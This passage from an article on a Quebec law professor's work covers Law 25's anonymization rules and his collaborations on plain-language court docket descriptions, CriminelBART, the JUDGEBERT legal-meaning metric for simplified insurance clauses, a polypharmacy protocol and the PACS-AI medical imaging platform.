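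The law matches the advice most closely on anonymization. Legislators kept the word "irreversibly" from the bill but added a test similar to Ontario's: it must be reasonable to expect, in the circumstances, that the information no longer identifies anyone. Under the 2024 regulation, organizations apply this test by removing direct identifiers and examining whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. After altering the data, they must show that the remaining risk is very low and reassess it periodically. The invented hospital file would fail because anyone who knew the man from Sillery could single him out.

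The law treats de-identified information differently. It requires organizations to take reasonable steps to limit the risk of re-identification but sets no level for that risk, although Déziel had criticized the bill's definition of "depersonalized" in particular.

Law 25 also addresses part of the Ligue's complaint about reuse. The Ligue wanted businesses and public bodies to destroy anonymized information. The law instead lets businesses keep it only for serious and legitimate purposes, and public bodies only for purposes in the public interest.

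Legislators kept the bill's basic approach to research access, which does not require prior approval by the CAI. Universities may still add their own controls. Université Laval, for example, requires its privacy office to authorize research that uses de-identified information from the university's files without consent. Déziel had feared that researchers would have to interpret the law alone. Those at Laval do not, but another university may interpret the same rules differently.

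Health researchers have to submit an ethics committee's decision with their request. Some of them can apply to Santé Québec as a single access centre, which resembles what the Ligue wanted. But Santé Québec also runs the public health system, so it is less independent of the data's users than the CAI would be.

No available document credits Déziel with any of these changes. In a cabinet memorandum, the Gouvernement du Québec named the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the CAI's recommendations as sources for Bill 64, but the memorandum predates his testimony. The CAI had also asked for anonymization criteria, and the three tests in Quebec's anonymization regulation closely follow European guidance from 2014. His testimony may have helped, but the law could easily have taken the same form without it.

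Déziel is not known to have testified or submitted a brief on the later health information bill, although he explained the resulting act to others. The legislature held hearings on the bill in January and February 2023 (Gouvernement du Québec, 2023). The CAI and the Ligue both submitted briefs.

The Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) made 74 recommendations in its latest five-year report, which covers Law 25, the health information act and the Commission's own capacity to act.

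## Research with computer scientists and health researchers

Much of Déziel's work with Université Laval's computer scientists concerns the plumitif, Quebec's court docket, which is an abbreviated public record of the parties, charges and steps in a case. Anyone can consult one for free at a courthouse, or for a fee on the website of SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information society. Plumitifs are hard to understand because they use abbreviations such as "n-resp.tr.ment", which means that the court found the accused not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder, and refer to sections of the Criminal Code without explaining them.

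Even experienced lawyers sometimes have trouble with criminal court dockets, according to *Evaluating Legal Accuracy of Neural Generators on the Generation of Criminal Court Dockets Description* (Garneau, Gaumond and colleagues, 2022). People who represent themselves cannot easily follow their own cases, and some citizens have suffered because insurers misread their dockets during background checks.

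### Plain descriptions of court dockets

Beauchemin, Garneau and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Intelligible Plumitifs Descriptions*, presented a system that rewrites a criminal plumitif in ordinary French. Déziel was one of the six authors. The system works in three steps:

1. It splits the plumitif into sections on the accused, the plaintiff and the charges, using fixed markers such as "ACC." for the accused.
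2. A model trained to recognize names, dates and similar items extracts nine kinds of information. The team labelled 816 plumitifs from eight judicial districts by hand to train and test this model, which scored 0.965 on a measure where 1 means no missed or false items.
3. The system inserts the information into ready-made sentences. The team wrote 66 patterns for this, 50 of them for the penalties, which can combine prison, fines, probation and community work in many ways.

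In one example, the court imposed 30 days in prison. The accused had already spent 39 days in custody, and the court gave him credit for 9 of them. In the system's description, he has 21 days left to serve.

To explain a charge, the system looks up the section's title in the Criminal Code and adds it to the sentence. A language model only chooses the preposition that joins the title to the rest of the sentence, and it chose correctly for 84% of 134 titles. The team did not let a model write freely because it might invent a charge or report a conviction that never happened.

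On test records, the system made extraction errors in 13% of cases and sentence-writing errors in 5%. The project's purpose was to produce descriptions that readers understood, but these figures count only failures to produce part of a description.

The team also worried about making the records too easy to use. Court records have long had what lawyers call practical obscurity. They are public, but someone has to go to a courthouse or pay a fee to see each one. A bulk release would remove that protection, because anyone could search the records and combine them with other data. The team cited more than 270 cases of identity theft linked to a security lapse on an American municipal court's website, an extortion scheme that relied on Canadian court data, and discrimination in hiring and housing.

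They therefore kept their dataset private and designed their web application to hold no plumitifs, so the user has to obtain one and paste it in. This prevents the application from becoming a searchable database of criminal records, but it does not stop an employer who already has a job applicant's plumitif from pasting it in. The applicant may still be better off if the employer reads an accurate description instead of guessing at the abbreviations.

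### CriminelBART and legal accuracy

The section titles used in the 2020 system did not always distinguish between offences. Section 348(1) of the Criminal Code, for example, covers several offences, including breaking in with the intent to commit a crime and the more serious offence of breaking in and committing one. The system gave both the same title. Adding the full text of the law would have made the description accurate but unreadable.

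The group then tried a language model that could write its own descriptions. In February 2021, Garneau, Gaumond and colleagues (2021) submitted a paper on it to a conference on AI and law under the title *CriminalBART*, though the published name is CriminelBART. The team started with BARThez, a general French model, and trained it further on criminal law texts from SOQUIJ. According to the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence and law* (2023), they tested it by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in, with separate tests on charges, legal provisions and privacy.

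In the 2022 study, Garneau and colleagues compared CriminelBART with BARThez and with a smaller network without earlier training. They trained all three on Plum2Text, a collection of 2,300 examples pairing docket entries with descriptions drawn from court judgments. Impaired driving and assault dominated the collection, so the team kept at most five examples for each section of the Code, which left 1,602 examples.

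Three people with legal training then scored the 267 descriptions that the three models produced from 89 docket entries. A description of the right offence started at 10 and could not fall below 6. A description of a related offence scored from 2 to 5, and a completely wrong one scored 1. Within these ranges, the annotators deducted a point for each invented or missing fact.

CriminelBART averaged 6.7, BARThez 5.3 and the untrained network 3.9. The annotators agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The advantage of legal training is consistent with *JuriBERT*, in which Douka, Abdine and colleagues (2021) found that French models specialized in law can outperform general ones.

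CriminelBART's average score of 6.7 was too low for court records. In one description, it placed a break-in inside a home, which tends to bring a longer sentence, although the docket did not include that detail. It also left out a sexual assault. Its average fell to 4.5 when an entry contained a charge, a plea and a verdict together. It scored 2 or less on five of eight sections absent from its training data.

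Some descriptions with serious errors could also score well on the scale. One that named the right offence but reported a stay of proceedings as a conviction would lose only two points and score 8 out of 10.

The team concluded that CriminelBART was not ready for use, and suggested that court clerks could correct its drafts, though clerks were already busy. These results are now mainly of historical interest because CriminelBART, with 139 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is tiny by current standards. The question of how to check legal text written by a model is still relevant, and some of the group studied it next.

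### JUDGEBERT and the meaning of simplified legal texts

In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo simplify insurance clauses instead of training a model to write, as they had before. They built a tool to measure how well the simplified version keeps the legal meaning of the original, which they judge by whether it conveys the details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Déziel and Michelle Albert-Rochette were the two authors from the law faculty.

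Legal meaning differs from ordinary meaning because synonyms can have different legal effects. The authors give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle". Under the definitions they take from Quebec's road safety code, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile.

An invented home insurance clause shows how this can mislead someone:

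| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The insurer does not cover damage caused by an automobile belonging to the insured. |
| Simplified | We do not pay for damage caused by your vehicle. |

The simplified sentence is shorter and reads better. Suppose the policyholder rides her bicycle into a parked car and causes $1,200 in damage. The original exclusion does not apply, because a bicycle is not an automobile. The simplified one appears to apply, so she may pay the $1,200 herself without making a claim.

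GPT-4 Turbo made a less obvious change in one of the published examples. The original clause removes an exclusion "under the following conditions", which GPT-4 Turbo changed to "under certain conditions", so a reader of the simplified version no longer knows where to find the conditions.

#### The FrJUDGE dataset

To train and test their tool, the researchers created FrJUDGE, a set of 297 French insurance passages with simplified versions. They took the passages from two standard Quebec forms, one for car insurance and one for home insurance, choosing passages of one to five sentences that a readability formula rated as difficult. GPT-4 Turbo simplified them all for less than US$5, while the budget for human annotation was US$5,000.

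Five French-speaking law students at Université Laval scored the results, after a training meeting and 15 practice examples. They had up to five minutes for each pair and did not see the rest of the contract. First they rated how easy the new text was to read and identified the type of clause, such as a definition or an exclusion. They then scored its legal meaning from 1 to 10, with a method adapted from the docket study:

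- If the simplification seemed accurate, the student started at 10.
- If it seemed imprecise, the student started at 6.
- If it was plainly wrong, it scored 1.

The students deducted one point for each invention, omission, contradiction or inconsistent use of a term. In the invented example, a student who noticed the problem with "vehicle" might start at 6, deduct a point and give a 5, while one who missed it would give a 10. The problem is fairly easy to miss because, under the rules, replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout a passage is not an inconsistency.

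The students often disagreed. Their agreement coefficient for legal meaning was only 0.10, compared with 0.84 in the docket study, and they gave the same score about a quarter of the time. Three were generally lenient and two were strict. If the coefficient counts a 9 and a 10 as a full disagreement, it exaggerates how much the students differed, but the two strict students gave the lowest score much more often than the others.

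The authors consider this normal, since lawyers interpret clauses differently. That is a fair point about law, but the disagreement causes a problem for the dataset, which uses the average of the five scores. If three students give a 10 and two give a 1, the average is 6.4. JUDGEBERT would then learn to rate the simplification as somewhat imprecise, although none of the five students rated it that way.

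#### Training and results

JUDGEBERT is a version of CamemBERT, a French language model with 112 million parameters. It takes an original passage and its simplification and predicts the score the students would give. The team trained it ten times, each time randomly dividing the passages into 60% for training, 10% for monitoring progress and 30% for the final test.

They trained a second version, JUDGEBERT-DA, on the same data plus 594 artificial pairs in which the two sentences were either identical or unrelated. These pairs prepared it for two sanity checks, in which a good measure should give identical sentences a score of at least 99% and unrelated sentences no more than 1%. For the second check, the team paired sentences from two Quebec laws on cars and driving, so that the sentences had similar vocabulary but different subjects.

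The table compares both versions with five existing measures. A correlation of 1 means a measure's scores rise and fall exactly with the students' scores, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| Measure | Correlation, simplifications only | Correlation, artificial pairs added | Identical pairs passed | Unrelated pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | Not reported | 0% | 0% |
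| JUDGEBERT-DA | Not reported | 0.97 | 100% | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.94 | 100% | 0% |
| LENS | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0% | 0.67% |
| Coverage | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| MeaningBERT | 0.17 | 0.81 | 100% | 0.67% |
| SBERT | 0.13 | 0.92 | 100% | 0% |

JUDGEBERT's most useful result is 0.74, because it comes from real simplifications. BERTScore, the best of the existing measures, scored 0.46. JUDGEBERT's typical error was 1.7 points out of 10, and the next lowest was 2.6, for LENS.

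The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because identical and unrelated pairs have extreme scores and a measure can get a high correlation just by telling them apart. SBERT's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.92 when the team added these pairs, though it was no better at judging simplifications. Only JUDGEBERT-DA passed both checks, and it had been trained on pairs of the same kind. The team did not publish JUDGEBERT-DA's correlation on simplifications alone, so it is unclear whether one version can both pass the checks and match the 0.74.

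For a company that wants to publish simplified contracts, a score that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. BERTScore and MeaningBERT gave higher scores than the students did on 82% of the test passages, while neither version of JUDGEBERT ever did. That would be valuable to such a company, but it is also odd, because a model trained to match human scores normally errs in both directions. The paper does not explain why JUDGEBERT erred only by scoring too low.

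#### Limits

Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour JUDGEBERT, because most of the other measures were built for English. They also note that FrJUDGE is small and covers only insurance, and that they did not test JUDGEBERT on other kinds of legal text. It may have learned patterns specific to these two forms and five students. The first version shows signs of this, since its errors were much larger on new passages than on those it was trained on.

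The students also judged each passage in isolation, whereas a court would read the whole contract and consider the facts. The authors say that only a court could fully test whether two texts have the same legal meaning, and that JUDGEBERT's scores are not legal advice. At this stage, JUDGEBERT seems better suited to finding doubtful simplifications for a lawyer to check than to approving simplifications without a lawyer.

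An insurance company and federal and Quebec research agencies helped fund the research. The team plans to add other types of insurance and clauses less specific to Quebec, and to try the method in other languages. JUDGEBERT is the latest of Déziel's three papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. He has no known 2026 paper with the computer scientists.

### Polypharmacy

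Déziel also worked on health data with Richard Khoury, a co-author of the 2020 docket paper and JUDGEBERT. They and fourteen co-authors from fields including pharmacy, medicine and physics published *Exploring polypharmacy with artificial intelligence* (Sirois, Khoury and colleagues, 2021), a plan to study the use of several medicines at once, known as polypharmacy.

Polypharmacy suits this kind of analysis because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of medicines. Just 20 medicines can form 15,504 different sets of five, even ignoring doses and the order in which patients started them. Researchers cannot examine each set separately, and many sets will have too few patients for ordinary statistics.

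The publication is a protocol, a plan that researchers publish before they have results, so it is not evidence that the method works. It does not show which part Déziel wrote. His only known joint publication from 2026, the one on following up trauma survivors, is also a health protocol.

### PACS-AI

Déziel's largest known health project is PACS-AI, the software at the centre of his CIFAR network. Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. Researchers have built many AI models to analyse these scans, but few reach hospitals, partly because each tends to need its own software. PACS-AI connects a hospital's existing archive to many models at once.

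*A responsible framework for applying artificial intelligence on medical images and signals* (Thériault-Lauzier, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a doctor uses the software. The doctor finds a patient's scan in a web application and chooses a compatible model. The software retrieves the images, converts them to the format the model needs, and displays the result. Each model comes with a "model facts" label that describes its purpose, its limits and the patients in its training data. According to CIFAR's *Integrated AI for Health Imaging*, doctors can report wrong predictions, and the software shows how well a model performs for different groups of patients.

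The Montréal Heart Institute and the University of Ottawa Heart Institute have used PACS-AI in a clinical study. The model in that study estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, from X-ray videos taken while doctors treat a heart attack. Enrolment had finished by 2024, but the article gives no results. At that time, hospitals in Canada and the United States were using PACS-AI only for research, and it still needed regulatory approval before doctors could use it in routine care.

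IVADO (2023), a Montreal AI consortium that supports the network, reported that the project's co-director, Robert Avram, hoped PACS-AI would become the cornerstone for bringing AI models into Canadian health care within three years. IVADO (2024) then announced that a pilot was under way and that the network would train "champion physicians" to run the software in more hospitals. The three years ended in mid-2026, and there is no sign that Avram's goal has been met. CIFAR's page, which lists a meeting in January 2026, still describes the software as not yet effectively implemented across Canada, though that description may be older than the meeting.

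#### Privacy and Déziel's legal contribution

PACS-AI runs on the hospital's own computers and deletes its copies of images 24 hours after a prediction. CIFAR, however, says that the software stores its predictions and the data used to make them, so that hospitals can hold users accountable. Both could be true if the software keeps a reference to the image in the hospital's archive. If it keeps another copy, the 24-hour limit protects patients less than it seems to.

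Smaller hospitals may lack powerful enough computers, so the team plans to let them send "anonymized" images to outside servers. That word may be too strong under Quebec law, because the hospital needs some way to link each image to a person so it can match the returned prediction to the right patient. "De-identified" is probably the better term, and privacy law would then continue to apply to the images.

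The 2024 article does not describe what each author did, so it is difficult to tell how much of the legal work on PACS-AI is Déziel's. Its byline lists him as having a JD, a first degree in law, but this may be a mistake because none of his profiles mention one. The clearest evidence of legal work is a 23-item checklist for researchers who publish medical AI models. Thériault-Lauzier and colleagues say they wrote it with contributors from several fields, including law. Déziel was the law professor among them, so he probably contributed to the checklist, though nothing connects him to a particular item.

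The checklist covers a model's regulatory status, its licence and the source of its training data. It doesn't cover whether patients consented to the use of their records, or what legal authority the developers had without consent. A hospital could therefore follow the whole checklist and still not know whether the developers obtained the data lawfully. The omission is surprising given Déziel's other work.

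The team has sought criticism on privacy. *Designing responsible AI tools for medical imaging*, an undated workshop description from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, invited participants to challenge the software's main features and propose alternatives. It credits legal experts with helping to develop PACS-AI but does not name them.

Déziel appeared on a panel about the project in Boston on 18 September 2025, with the cardiologist Pascal Thériault-Lauzier and Simon Du Perron, a privacy lead at the financial group Desjardins. According to the programme, IAPP's *Case Study* (2025), the team's measures for responsible AI include interviews with patients about their expectations. Déziel's own research has a similar aim, but the programme does not identify the interviewers or include the patients' answers.
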